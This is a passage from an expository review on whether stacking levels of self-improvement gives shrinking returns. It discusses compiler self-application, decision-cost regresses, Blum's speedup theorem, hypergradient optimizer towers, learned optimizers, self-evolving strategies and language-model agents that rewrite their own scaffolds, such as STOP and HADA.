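Readings from more towns in the same region can never give more than half a bit of information about the nation, because that region may be unusual. But readings from 100 regions give more information about the nation than about any one region. The inequality still holds, because it compares the information about the nation with the information about all 100 regional values together. An upper level of learning therefore needs many kinds of task, and extra tasks of a familiar kind soon stop helping.

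How much a reading tells us about a layer is also different from how much it helps to know that layer. Before any readings, the correction for a new town in a new region has a variance of 3. Knowing the national value exactly would reduce this to 2, and knowing the regional value as well would reduce it to 1. The two layers help equally here, although a single reading carries less than half as much information about the nation. If regions differed more from one another than towns within a region do, knowing the regional value would help more than knowing the town's own. The argument therefore predicts that higher levels need more varied data, but not that they bring smaller gains once they have it.

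### Self-application can reach a fixed point

Compiler design offers an example of a tool that soon stops producing anything new when applied to itself. An *interpreter* runs a program by decoding each instruction when it reaches it, which wastes time if the same instruction comes up often. A *compiler* avoids this by translating the whole program in advance. Interpreters are easier to write, but they run programs more slowly.

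A *program specializer*, or partial evaluator, takes a program and part of its input, and produces a version of the program that needs only the rest of the input. If a program calculates *x* to the power *n*, and *n* is always 5, a specializer can make the decisions that depend on *n* in advance and leave only *x* × (*x*²)².

The computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura realised in 1971 that a specializer could turn interpreters into compilers. Sestoft and Søndergaard (2024), in *The Genesis of Mix*, set out this idea and its extensions, now known as the *Futamura projections*. Write mix(*p*, *d*) for the program that results from specializing *p* to a known first input *d*. The projections are

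translated program = mix(interpreter, original program)

compiler = mix(mix, interpreter)

compiler generator = mix(mix, mix)

In the first projection, the specializer does the interpreter's decoding in advance for one program, which amounts to translating that program. The second prepares a specializer to work on one interpreter, and the result can translate any program that the interpreter can run. The third prepares a specializer to work on specializers, and the result can produce a compiler from any interpreter.

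A fourth step adds nothing. Call the compiler generator cogen. Because it is mix specialized to the input mix, it does the same job as running mix on mix and some other program *p*, so cogen(*p*) = mix(mix, *p*). Putting mix in place of *p* gives

cogen(mix) = mix(mix, mix) = cogen.

The compiler generator has reproduced itself, and repeating the step will produce the same program forever.

In *Mix*, Jones, Sestoft and Søndergaard (1989) measured how much time each projection saved. They used an interpreter for a tiny programming language and a test program that calculated 5⁵ in a deliberately laborious way. The times in the table include preparing the programs and tidying up the results.

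| Job | Without the new program | With it | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test program | 21.82 s, using the interpreter | 2.70 s, using the translated program | 8.1 |
| Translate the test program | 1.42 s, using mix | 0.60 s, using the compiler | 2.4 |
| Produce the compiler | 15.68 s, using mix | 7.12 s, using cogen | 2.2 |
| Produce cogen | 72.34 s, using mix | 49.60 s, using cogen | 1.5 |

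The speedups shrink at every step, as expected if higher levels add little, but this steady decline depends partly on what the timings include. For specialization alone, the speedups were 8.1, 1.9, 2.3 and 1.6, so producing the compiler sped up more than translating the program did.

Each row also measures a different job. The two ways of translating the test program give identical translations, so the later projections speed up only the translation, not the program itself, and they take time to set up. Using mix to produce the compiler takes 15.68 seconds, and the compiler then saves 0.82 seconds per translation, so there is a net saving only from the twentieth program of this size onward. The speedup in the last row helps only someone who already has cogen and wants to make it again.

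In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky gives the simpler example of an optimizing compiler that compiles itself, speeds up once and never improves again. Suppose the first working copy is slow because a crude older compiler translated it. It takes 60 seconds to compile its own source code, and the result is an optimized copy that does the same job in 30 seconds. Both copies implement the same source code, so when the fast copy compiles that code, it produces a copy identical to itself, which also takes 30 seconds.

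Yudkowsky compares this to buying a single bond. If an investor puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest, the investment grows by 4 per cent a year, reaching about $324,000 after 30 years. The compiler has no equivalent of reinvested interest, since running faster doesn't give it new ways to speed up programs.

These fixed points arise because specializers and compilers preserve a program's meaning. A tool's output depends only on what it computes, and making it faster doesn't change that. A learner that alters its improver can change what the improver computes, so the improver's next output may be different. Jones and colleagues say that specialization can speed programs up by a large constant factor, but is unlikely to do more in general. Finding a different method can bring much larger gains, for example if its running time grows in proportion to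 the number of items instead of doubling with each extra one.

A program can reach a fixed point while better programs remain undiscovered. Jones and colleagues cite a proof by Jan Heering that, in general, no finite set of simplification rules makes the fullest possible use of the known input. Improvements to mix also came from outside the self-application loop. In mid-1984, after the researchers changed programming languages, their attempts at self-application still produced programs that were trivial, enormous or never finished. One filled the remaining 20 megabytes of disk space on the department's server.

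The breakthrough was to mark in advance which parts of a program depended only on the known input, so that a specializer could calculate those parts immediately and leave the rest for later. Without this analysis, the generated compilers were typically about a hundred times larger and much less efficient. Specializing mix to itself could not have led to this idea, because the result would have done the same job as before.

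The gain also depends on how much waste there is to remove. Jones and colleagues point out that programmers increasingly stack interpreters, each of which multiplies the running time. If two interpreters each slow a program down eightfold, removing one makes it eight times as fast, and removing the other multiplies its speed by eight again. The second gain is as large as the first because both levels had equal waste.

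### Deciding how to decide takes time

Even when a higher level can find better methods, looking for them takes time that the learner could spend on the task. Economists face the same difficulty when they try to explain why people make imperfect decisions. They may suppose that calculating the best action takes too much effort, so people choose the best way to decide, given the effort each way requires. But choosing a way to decide also takes calculation. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) asks why people who are imperfect at the first choice should be perfect at the second. Adding a third choice, about how to choose a way to decide, raises the same question.

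In one of Lipman's examples, a person can take $100 or a gamble that pays $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The person can see the number, so in principle they have all the information they need, but working out whether it is prime takes effort.

Suppose the person thinks both answers are equally likely, and that finding out costs $30 worth of time. Without calculating, either choice is worth $100 on average. Calculating first gives $100 half the time and $200 the other half, an average of $150, or $120 after the cost. This calculation is the base level. At level 1, the person might spend $5 looking for a cheaper test and find one that costs $10. After both costs, the average is $135, so level 1 adds $15.

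Level 2 would improve the search for tests, but it could save at most the remaining $15. However many levels the person adds, the average can't exceed $150, so all the levels above the base can gain at most $30 in total. If each level gained at least $1, there could be no more than 30 of them. If the person keeps adding levels without end, the gains must eventually become as small as we like, though they need not shrink at every step, since one level might gain more than the level before it.

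This reasoning is most convincing for a single decision. If the person faces a thousand similar gambles, the cheaper test saves $20 on each, and even a $1,000 search for a better way to find tests may be worthwhile, because the maximum saving has risen from $30 to $30,000. A cheaper method can also make new tasks worth attempting. If the answer is worth $50, an $80 test is not worthwhile, but a $10 test leaves the person $40 better off. The limit on gains from higher levels therefore depends on how many tasks the learner will face and which of them better methods would make worth attempting.

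Lipman's own result removes a different worry, that the regress makes the idea of choosing a decision procedure sensibly incoherent. He starts with a set of possible actions and adds every procedure for resolving the person's uncertainty about them. The person may be uncertain about those procedures too, for instance about how long a calculation will take, so he adds procedures for resolving that uncertainty, and so on. He looks for a set of options *O* that satisfies

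*O* = *D*(*U*(*O*)),

where *U*(*O*) is the person's uncertainty about the options in *O*, and *D* gives all the options available for dealing with that uncertainty. Once the set satisfies this equation, another level adds nothing to it.

An ordinary infinite sequence of levels may not be long enough to reach such a set. A procedure could investigate an uncertainty from the first level, then one from the second, then one from the third, without end. This procedure belongs to no finite level, so combining all the finite levels still leaves it out. Lipman extends the sequence with *transfinite* numbers, which count past infinity. He proves that the set eventually stops growing if there is a limit, even an infinite one, on how many sources of uncertainty one calculation can draw on. Under stricter limits on the calculations, the ordinary sequence is enough.

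The economist constructs all these levels, so the person doesn't have to think through them. The person then chooses the option that seems best, which may be to act without further thought. As in the Gödel machine, one comparison covers every level. But the Gödel machine needs a proof that its choice is better, while Lipman's decision-maker relies on impressions that may be badly wrong. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so some doubt will always remain about whether a procedure is worth the effort.

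We can't infer how much each level is worth from the existence of a fixed point. Lipman takes the person's impressions as given, and his proof doesn't show how to construct the final set of options from the facts of a problem. The case for shrinking gains therefore has to rest on the costs, as in the gamble, rather than on the regress.

### Some problems have no fastest program

All of this suggests limits on improvement, but the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program, or even one close to the fastest. His *speedup theorem* allows us to choose almost any size of speedup in advance. For example, there is a problem with yes-or-no answers such that, if any program solves it in *T*(*n*) steps on input *n*, another solves it in at most

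log₂ *T*(*n*)

steps on all but finitely many inputs. If the first program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on an input where the speedup applies, the second takes at most 1,000. The theorem applies to the second program as well, so a third is faster again on large enough inputs, and the sequence never ends.

Blum's proof constructs such a problem from a list of all programs. For each input, a fixed rule sets the correct answer by running programs from the list under time limits that are stricter for programs further down. If a program finishes within its limit, the rule can set the correct answer to the opposite of the program's output and remove the program from the list, because its output is now wrong. A program that solves the problem is never removed, so it must exceed its time limit on nearly every input.

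Most of the time spent applying this rule goes into checking the earliest programs on the list, because they have the loosest limits. A faster solution replaces these checks with a short table showing which early programs the rule ever strikes off, and on which inputs. After the last of those inputs, the early programs can no longer affect the answer, so the solution can ignore them. Extending the table to cover more of the early programs makes the solution even faster.

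In general, no computation can produce these tables. A program that has always exceeded its limit might still finish in time on some later input, and no amount of watching can rule this out. Each correct table exists and is finite, but we have no general way to recognise it. In 1971, Blum proved that no computable procedure can take any program for such a problem and always return one that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. A self-improving machine could adopt a guessed table, but the table's mistakes might appear only on inputs the machine hadn't tested.

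An improver may therefore be unable to find better programs even if they exist at every stage. Hutter's algorithm doesn't contradict Blum's theorem because its speed is guaranteed only relative to programs whose correctness and speed it can prove. Levin search rules out endless large speedups for problems with quickly checkable answers, because it is at most a constant factor slower than the fastest program.

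The exceptions in the theorem also matter in practice, because each further speedup may begin only at a larger input, and the starting points can soon exceed any input a real machine will receive. For a limited set of inputs, a program could store all the answers, and no method could do much better than looking them up. Blum designed his problem to have no fastest program, so the theorem doesn't establish that useful problems behave this way.

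Hutter gives a more familiar example, multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd showed in 1982 that, for any method in a broad family like the one whose steps grow as *n*²·⁸¹, there is another with a slightly smaller exponent. But the exponent can't fall below 2, because the answer alone contains *n*² numbers, so the reductions must eventually become tiny even though they never run out.

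## What happened when levels were stacked in optimizers and evolving populations?

The general arguments don't establish how large the gain from each level is, so we have to measure it. We can start with *optimizers*, the procedures that change a network's weights during training. One optimizer can adjust another using the same rule, so researchers can stack as many as they like. Evolving populations allow similar stacks, in which each parameter controls how fast the one below it changes.

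### Gradient descent on the step size

Write *w*ᵢ for a network's weights after *i* steps and *g*ᵢ for the gradient there, a list of numbers showing how fast the error *f* rises as each weight rises. If αᵢ is the step size that led to *w*ᵢ, then

*w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₋₁ − αᵢ*g*ᵢ₋₁.

A slightly larger αᵢ would have moved the weights further in the direction −*g*ᵢ₋₁. To find the effect on the error, we multiply each weight's extra movement by its entry in *g*ᵢ and add up the results:

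∂*f*(*w*ᵢ)/∂αᵢ = −*g*ᵢ · *g*ᵢ₋₁.

This quantity is the *hypergradient*. Moving the step size against it gives the rule

αᵢ₊₁ = αᵢ + κ(*g*ᵢ · *g*ᵢ₋₁).

This is the exact form of the temperature forecaster's adjuster, since the product is positive when two successive gradients point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. Baydin, Martínez Rubio and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, found that the method needs little extra computation and stores only one extra gradient.

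The same reasoning applies to κ, the setting for how strongly the adjuster reacts, because κ affected α, which affected the weights. Writing *h*ᵢ for *g*ᵢ · *g*ᵢ₋₁, the rule for level 2 is

κᵢ₊₁ = κᵢ + μ*h*ᵢ*h*ᵢ₋₁.

The adjuster now reacts more strongly after the step size changes twice in a row in the same direction, and less strongly after the change reverses direction. A level 3 could adjust μ in the same way.

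Suppose there is one weight, *w*, and the error is *w*²/2, so the gradient is *w* and the error is lowest at *w* = 0. The weight starts at 10, with α = 0.1, κ = 0.001 and μ = 0.0000001. The table shows the weight after each step.

| Step | No adjuster | Level 1 adjusts α | Level 2 also adjusts κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 8.10 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 5.43 | 5.14 |
| 4 | 6.56 | 3.82 | 3.28 |

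Level 1 needs two gradients, so it first helps at step 2. Level 2 needs three, so it first helps at step 3, and each further level would start one step later. The values chosen for κ and μ affect the size of each gain but not the delay.

Working out these formulas by hand soon becomes impractical, especially for optimizers with several settings, such as Adam, which adapts the step size separately for each weight. Chandra and colleagues instead used the software that already calculates the gradients. This software normally treats the step size as a constant, but they kept the connection between the step size and the latest weights. They cut the connections to earlier steps so that the calculation would not grow with every step. An optimizer can then use any other optimizer, including a copy of itself, to adjust its settings.

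### What taller towers gain

Baydin and colleagues had predicted that taller towers would depend less on the numbers people choose. Chandra and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, giving every level in a tower the same starting step size. Each added level reduced the result's sensitivity to that step size by roughly a factor of ten. After five or six levels, adding more made no visible difference to the plotted results, and the researchers thought three or four would be enough in practice.

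On a logarithmic scale, the first few levels each add roughly the same gain, and later levels add nothing. The gain is only in tolerance of settings that are too low. Every tower did badly with starting values above 100, probably because such large steps make the error too noisy to show which way to adjust.

The 2022 version of the study tested larger networks, and training failed if the upper levels' step sizes started too large. Chandra and colleagues therefore used one scheme for setting the upper levels when the bottom step size started low and another when it started higher. Some of the tolerance in these tests may come from that choice, since a user would need to know which scheme to apply.

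Final performance improved much less consistently than tolerance did. In a longer MNIST test, a plain learner with its step size fixed at 0.01 got 8.99 per cent of the digits wrong. An adjuster that used RMSprop, another standard optimizer, reduced this to 4.52 per cent and ended with a step size of 0.592. Fixing the step size at 0.592 from the start cut the error to 2.52 per cent. The adjuster lost about two percentage points by taking time to reach a good value, so a level 2 that made it faster could have gained roughly that much.

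Even level 1 may not help if a person has already chosen a good step size. On a small language model trained on Tolstoy, an expert's fixed step size gave a perplexity of 5.27, and an adjuster starting from the same value gave 5.41. The difference was well within the variation between runs. The adjuster helped when the starting value was too low, reducing perplexity from 8.71 to 6.51.

The best evidence for a second adjuster comes from a 152-layer image network learning a new collection of photographs. Starting from a step size of 0.000001, the network got 91.5 per cent of them wrong without an adjuster and 11 per cent wrong with one. A second adjuster (level 2) again extended the range of workable starting values, letting the network make significant progress from 0.01, but Chandra and colleagues do not report that it beat a well-chosen step size.

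Each level added only 1 to 2 per cent to the running time, so requiring equal computing time hardly changes these comparisons. The limit is more likely to arise because the whole tower can tune only a few numbers. Every level also uses the error at the next step to guide its changes. Chandra and colleagues cite work showing that a related method favours short-term gains, and a higher level that uses the same measure cannot correct this.

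### Optimizers that train optimizers

A *learned optimizer* replaces the formula for changing a network's weights with a small neural network, so that training can change the update method. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) trained one on about 6,000 tasks in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*. The base learner here is a network together with the learned optimizer that updates its weights. Level 1 is the process that trains the learned optimizer, which in this case is a search through random variations, with Adam making the updates.

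The learned optimizer did better than standard optimizers that used a single setting for every task, and about as well as standard ones after a modest search for good settings. The researchers then used it instead of Adam at level 1 to train new optimizers from random starting weights. None of its training tasks had resembled training an optimizer, but the new optimizers improved about as quickly as they did with Adam for 10,000 steps, then got worse. The learned optimizer had been trained on runs of 10,000 steps, which may explain why it failed on longer ones.

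Metz and colleagues compare a learned optimizer training itself to a compiler compiling itself for the first time. This showed that the optimizer could generalize, but the new improver was no better than the one it replaced, so it didn't add to the gain from level 1. The chain also still began with human work, because Adam, a hand-designed optimizer, had trained the first learned optimizer.

A few months later, the group removed Adam altogether. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) started with ten learned optimizers with random weights and used them to train one another. About every three hours, the program compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimizer that was training it. Half the time, it then assigned a different trainer from the population. This selection procedure served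 as level 2 and was itself fixed.

At first, the optimizers learned slowly or broke down. After several days they performed about as well as Adam with one setting for all tasks, and they began to train one another faster. By the end they outperformed Adam with its step size tuned separately for each task, at least on the kinds of task they had trained on. Metz and colleagues describe this as a positive feedback loop.

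The feedback loop was real, but the acceleration began when the improvers barely worked, and almost any competent optimizer would have sped up training at that stage. Measuring the gain from self-training would require a second population with Adam as its fixed trainer and the same amount of computing, and the researchers report no such run. The original run used 500,000 processor cores for ten days, equivalent to about 13,700 years on one core.

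Later work put more computation into learned optimizers for ordinary use. According to *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), the developers of one of these, VeLO, used 4,000 months of computing time on Google's TPU chips. They reported that it trained networks four times as fast as Adam with a tuned step size on half of their test tasks, and 16 times as fast on 14 per cent. Users must tell VeLO in advance how many steps training will take.

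VeLO also did best on tasks similar to those it was trained on. *VeLO* (2022) reports that most of the runs used to train it lasted between 200 and 20,000 steps, and that it became unstable on some runs of up to 100,000 steps. Extra training on longer runs fixed this but took considerable compute. On some kinds of network, VeLO beat Adam at small sizes but only matched it or did worse at larger ones. On a problem involving molecules, it did only about as well as the mid-range Adam settings tried.

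VeLO's full test set of 109 tasks includes training other learned optimizers, but the main results exclude this kind of task because it is uncommon. Those results therefore show how useful a large effort at level 1 can be, but do not measure a higher level.

### An evolution strategy that evolves itself

An *evolution strategy* searches for good solutions by sampling candidates around a central point, scoring them and moving the point towards the better ones. People usually decide how much weight each candidate gets. In *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization*, Lange, Schaul and colleagues (2022) used a neural network with fewer than 500 parameters to decide this instead. They evolved the network's parameters at level 1 with CMA-ES, a well-known strategy designed by people.

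The learned strategy generally did better than standard ones at training image classifiers and simulated robots, although it had been trained only on mathematical functions with at most ten variables. It could also vary how far it moved after each generation, but these step sizes settled quickly, and fixing them hardly affected the results. Most of the benefit therefore came from how the strategy weighted the candidates.

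The researchers next tried a strategy that evolved itself from random parameters. It used its current rule to decide where to sample possible replacements for itself, tested them, and adopted any that performed better. At first this was little more than random search, but later versions searched using what earlier ones had learned.

Lange and colleagues compared three improvers at level 1: CMA-ES, a learned strategy frozen after earlier training, and the strategy that replaced itself. The frozen strategy improved scores fastest on the training functions, but the strategy it produced did poorly on the simulated robots. The other two produced strategies that worked on the robots. The researchers suggest that a strategy that must both solve problems and keep improving itself is less likely to fit its training tasks too closely.

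Self-reference could therefore replace a good human design, as it had in the networks that Kirsch and Schmidhuber ran without an outer optimizer. It is less clear whether self-reference adds anything to an improver that is already good. The frozen strategy had earlier training while the self-replacing one started at random, so the ability to change was not the only difference between them. Starting both from the same trained strategy would isolate the effect of self-replacement.

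### Three necessary loops

Miconi (2023), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, built a system with three loops and removed them to see the effect. In each trial, a network of 70 artificial neurons received two signals, each 0 or 1, and had to respond with 0 or 1. For instance, it might have to indicate whether the signals matched, which required storing the first until the second arrived. A reward then changed the network's connections. Over 400 trials, the network had to learn through these changes which of the possible tasks it had been given.

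The third loop was evolution, which set each connection's initial strength and how readily it changed. Evolution ran for 1,000 generations of 500 networks on 14 tasks, which did not include the same-or-different task or its opposite. The evolved networks could still learn the same-or-different task from rewards. Before evolution, networks with the same learning rule hardly learned anything. When Miconi let evolution run but prevented rewards from changing the connections, the networks failed even on the 14 training tasks.

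The within-trial memory belongs to the base learner, the changes to connections are level 1, and evolution is level 2. Both levels were necessary, so neither had a negligible effect. But Miconi had chosen tasks that required memory within a trial and learning across trials. A larger network might have solved these tasks without changing its connections, by storing everything in its activity.

Miconi acknowledges that the innermost loop is closer to "learning to memorize" than to learning in general. The experiment therefore shows that three nested processes can work together and that this small system needed all of them. It does not show how much an extra level speeds up learning when the level below already works.

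### Recent work above level 1

*High-Order Deep Meta-Learning with Category-Theoretic Interpretation* (Mguni, 2025) presents a design meant for stacks of any height. Each level creates practice tasks that are difficult for the learner below and uses them to improve how that learner adapts. Mguni lists the design, a mathematical description of it and some applications as contributions, but not a measurement of what each level adds.

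*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for HADA, a system with several levels. At the bottom, an optimizer called differential evolution searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. At level 1, a trained neural network adjusts the optimizer's settings during the search. At level 2, a language-model agent rewrites the code of both the optimizer and the network. At level 3, another agent rewrites the level 2 agent's instructions and can also rewrite its own.

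The score measures how much of the distance from the starting value to the best possible value a method covers, as a fraction averaged over 16 test functions. Differential evolution scored 0.862 alone and 0.883 with the level 1 network. After 100 rounds of rewriting by the two agents, the score was 0.967, compared with 0.894 for the best human-designed method. Level 1 removed about 15 per cent of the distance that differential evolution alone had left, and the two agents together removed about 72 per cent of the distance remaining after level 1.

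The gain grew at the higher level, but the methods did not use equal resources. Every method had the same number of attempts on each test function, but that count excludes the 100 rounds of designing, training and testing. The agents also drew on a language model's prior knowledge of optimizers, which the level 1 network lacked. Yu and colleagues describe their result as a 121.7 per cent leap over the best human-designed method, but they measure both scores from that of the worst method tested, which makes the gain sound larger than a rise from 0.894 to 0.967.

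Yu and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents couldn't change the level 1 network, and it scored 0.904. They tried other language models and another starting optimizer, but they report no run without the level 3 agent, so we can't tell how much each of the two agents contributed to the improvement.

The record of the main run gives some indirect evidence. At round 63, the level 3 agent first changed its own instructions to look for truly new designs. It then told the level 2 agent to give the network information about progress and combine different kinds of search. The score rose from 0.918 to 0.971 in the quicker tests used during the run. But this was a single event, and earlier rounds had already explored several of the parts involved.

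People had also given the level 3 agent some of its best advice. Its original instructions already stated that level 2 agents tended to make small changes to settings, that this had held scores back for more than 20 rounds, and that they should try different algorithms. The final version made this stricter by listing small changes the agent should reject.

### When evolution rewards higher levels

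Of these experiments, only Chandra and colleagues' towers and *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution* (Lu, Towers and Foerster, 2023) build a stack one level at a time while keeping everything else the same. The latter does so in a very simple setting where the levels are just numbers.

Each member of their population has a list of numbers *x*⁰, *x*¹, …, *x*ⁿ, where the raised figures are labels rather than powers. Its fitness is *x*⁰. In every generation, each number increases by the one above it, plus some random noise:

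*x*ⁱₜ₊₁ = *x*ⁱₜ + *x*ⁱ⁺¹ₜ + noise, for *i* < *n*

*x*ⁿₜ₊₁ = *x*ⁿₜ + noise.

Here *x*¹ sets how fast fitness rises, *x*² sets how fast *x*¹ rises, and so on. Lu and colleagues call *n* the *order* of meta-learning, which corresponds to the number of meta-levels. Selection acts only on *x*⁰, so no separate procedure improves the higher numbers.

The researchers compared *top-1 selection*, which fills each new generation with altered copies of the single fittest member, with *top-k selection*, which copies the *k* fittest. They considered two populations that were identical except that one member had a higher *x*ⁿ in the second. For *n* above 1, they proved that this advantage does not change the member's expected number of descendants after *n* + 1 generations under top-1 selection. Under top-k selection with *k* of at least 2, it increases this number.

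This is because a change in *x*ⁿ takes *n* generations to affect fitness. Under top-1 selection, the whole population descends from one member after the first round. By the time a higher *x*ⁿ could affect fitness, the lineage carrying it has either taken over or died out for unrelated reasons. If at least two members survive each round, their lineages can coexist until the difference in fitness appears.

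The success-story algorithm has a similar weakness, since it follows a single learner and can undo a change that would have helped later. Lange and colleagues' self-evolving strategy also kept only the best replacement. However, the theorem covers only this simple world of numbers. There, it shows that a population can select for higher levels without anyone measuring them directly.

The theorem gives the direction of selection but not the size of the gain. To measure the gain, Lu and colleagues simulated populations of 2,048 with top-2 selection and averaged 1,024 runs. Over long periods, fitness grew approximately as *t*ⁿ, so each added order raised the exponent by one. Under top-1 selection, the number of orders made little difference.

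They also tried a self-referential version in which the top number increases by its own value instead of staying constant apart from noise, and fitness grew exponentially. The researchers think this exact form of self-reference would be unsuitable in most settings.

### How long a level takes to pay

A simplified calculation, not one of Lu and colleagues' experiments, shows why time matters so much. It applies the update rule without noise or selection. Suppose the top number starts at 1 and all the others start at 0. With two orders, *x*² stays at 1, *x*¹ goes 0, 1, 2, 3, and fitness goes 0, 0, 1, 3. With *n* orders, fitness after *t* rounds is the number of ways to choose *n* things from *t*.

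| Order | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 45 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 1 | 120 | 161,700 |
| 4 | 0 | 210 | 3.9 million |
| 5 | 0 | 252 | 75 million |
| 6 | 0 | 210 | 1.2 billion |

After *t* rounds, going from order *n* to order *n* + 1 multiplies fitness by (*t* − *n*)/(*n* + 1), so it helps only if there are more than 2*n* + 1 rounds. After three rounds, adding a second order leaves fitness unchanged and adding a third reduces it. After ten rounds, the fifth order gives the highest fitness. After 100 rounds, adding a sixth order still multiplies fitness by about 16.

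With the number of rounds fixed, this multiplier shrinks at every level. Over ten rounds, going from order 1 to order 2 multiplies fitness by 4.5, and the next four steps multiply it by 2.7, 1.75, 1.2 and 0.83. But the differences in fitness grow from 35 to 75 to 90 before falling to 42 and then −42. Even in this simple system, whether gains shrink depends on whether they are measured as ratios or differences, and on how long the system runs.

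The reversal depends on having only one unit to place, so putting it at a higher level means taking it from a lower one. If every number started at 1, an extra order would never reduce fitness. Over ten rounds, fitness would reach 11, 56, 176, 386, 638 and 848 for orders 1 to 6. Each added order would still multiply fitness by less, from 5.1 for the second order to 1.3 for the sixth.

In the self-referential version, a single number, *x*¹, doubles every round because it is added to itself. If *x*¹ starts at 1 and fitness at 0, fitness reaches 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 after ten rounds. An endless stack with every number above fitness starting at 1 would give the same result, because each of those numbers would also double every round. So the exponential growth comes from assuming that every level helps the one below equally, however high that level is and however far the system has already improved.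 The rule also doesn't limit fitness or penalize adding a level.

### Forecasts with up to three orders

Lu and colleagues then gave the population a task in which fitness was higher the closer the number *x*⁰ came to a function that changed over time. They used 16,384 members, kept the best 1,024 in each generation and ran 4,096 generations. The table shows the average error over 64 runs, so lower is better.

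| Function to follow | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | – | 0.00037 | 0.0094 | 0.050 |
| *t*² | 13,000,000 | 7.5 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| sin(*t*) | 0.066 | 0.0010 | 0.00094 | 0.012 |
| sin(*t* sin(*t*)) | 2.4 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

This comparison uses nearly the same amount of computation at each order, since an extra order adds only one more number to update and the populations and running times are the same. For sin(*t*), the first order cut the error by a factor of 66 and the second by only 6 per cent. The third made it nearly 13 times as large. For sin(*t* sin(*t*)), which swings faster and faster, the three orders cut the error by factors of 3.6, 2.2 and 1.9.

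For *t*², the second order cut the error almost tenfold and the third by about a quarter. The first order cut it by much more, though the exact amount is doubtful. Lu and colleagues say they divided time by 100, which would keep *t*² to at most about 1,700 during the run, but they report an error of 13 million.

The function *t* rises at a constant rate, which one order can learn. A second order adds only noise, which builds up as it passes down through the levels. This probably explains why the error rose 25-fold with the second order and another fivefold with the third.

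Noise may also explain the reversal on sin(*t*). The researchers tried five noise strengths for each experiment, but each time they applied the same strength to every number in the list. Less noise at the top level might have let a third order help, or at least do less harm. But measured as factors, the gains shrank with each added order in all three rows that include order 0.

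## Can agents built on language models improve their own improver?

In Lu and colleagues' simulations, a change to a number always gave another usable number, but most random edits to a program break it. EURISKO wrote good heuristics only after Lenat had split them into very small pieces. Language models remove much of this difficulty. Given a program and its mistakes, a model trained on a lot of code can write a change with a reasonable chance of working. Since 2023, researchers have used such models to build agents that rewrite their own programs.

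### A frozen model inside editable code

These agents combine a language model with an ordinary program, called a *scaffold*, that writes the prompts, runs tools such as a file editor, stores notes and controls when to try again. Suppose a scaffold prompts the model once to fix a bug. A new version could request five solutions, test them all and keep the best, and it would probably fix more bugs with the same model. An agent that writes software can make this change itself, because its scaffold is also software.

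The model's weights stay frozen because retraining a large model takes far more computing than editing a scaffold. People usually also fix the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing which versions to build on. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the agent's code and saved versions as what the system can change, and the model and test results as outside resources. If those resources are fixed, one unchanging program with access to them could simulate the whole self-editing process. Rewriting the scaffold therefore can't make an impossible task possible, but it can make success much more likely.

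The base learner here is the agent as it works on its tasks, and the level 1 improver is whatever edits that agent. A gain at level 2 comes from edits that make later edits better. In *Gödel Agent*, an early design of this kind, the agent rewrites its own logic guided only by high-level goals in its prompt. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, it does this by monkey patching, or replacing parts of a program while it runs. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, as the first coding agent to edit its entire codebase with no separate improver.

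### An improver that takes itself as input

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short improver program that takes a program, a function *u* that scores programs, and a language model *L*. The improver asks *L* for several better versions of the program, scores them with *u* and returns the best.

The improver is also a program, so it can improve itself if something can score it. Zelikman and colleagues score an improver by letting it work on a set of tasks and averaging the scores of the resulting programs. If it produces three programs that score 60, 70 and 80 per cent, the improver's own score is 70. They call this average the *meta-utility*, *û*. Each round then gives the improver its own code:

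*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*).

The main test task was to predict whether a ten-digit binary string had an odd or even number of ones in certain hidden positions, after training on examples with some wrong labels. Average accuracy on new cases rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. GPT-3.5 started slightly ahead of GPT-4, at 65 per cent accuracy compared with 61 per cent, but only 12 per cent of its runs improved by at least 3 per cent. The ideas in its output were often reasonable, but the code implementing them was too simple or wrong.

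The researchers then took a good improver from the fourth round under GPT-4 and tried it on five new tasks without changing it further.

| Task | Starting program (%) | After the original improver (%) | After the improved improver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between grids of text | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| Satisfying logical conditions | 0 | 21.2 | 75.1 |
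| Dividing a network in two | 0 | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| Odd or even, with correct labels | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 |

The new improver did better on every task, so self-editing had produced a better level 1. These results don't show whether it was also better at improving improvers. Meta-utility measures how well an improver works on ordinary tasks, and Zelikman and colleagues point out that the best program by this measure isn't necessarily the best at improving itself.

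One of GPT-3.5's failed improvers shows how the two can differ. It randomly replaced pieces of text, with a low probability for each line. If that probability were 1 per cent, a 20-line solution would stay unchanged 82 per cent of the time, but a 200-line improver only 13 per cent of the time. The method would seem almost harmless on short solutions but would usually damage the improver when applied to itself.

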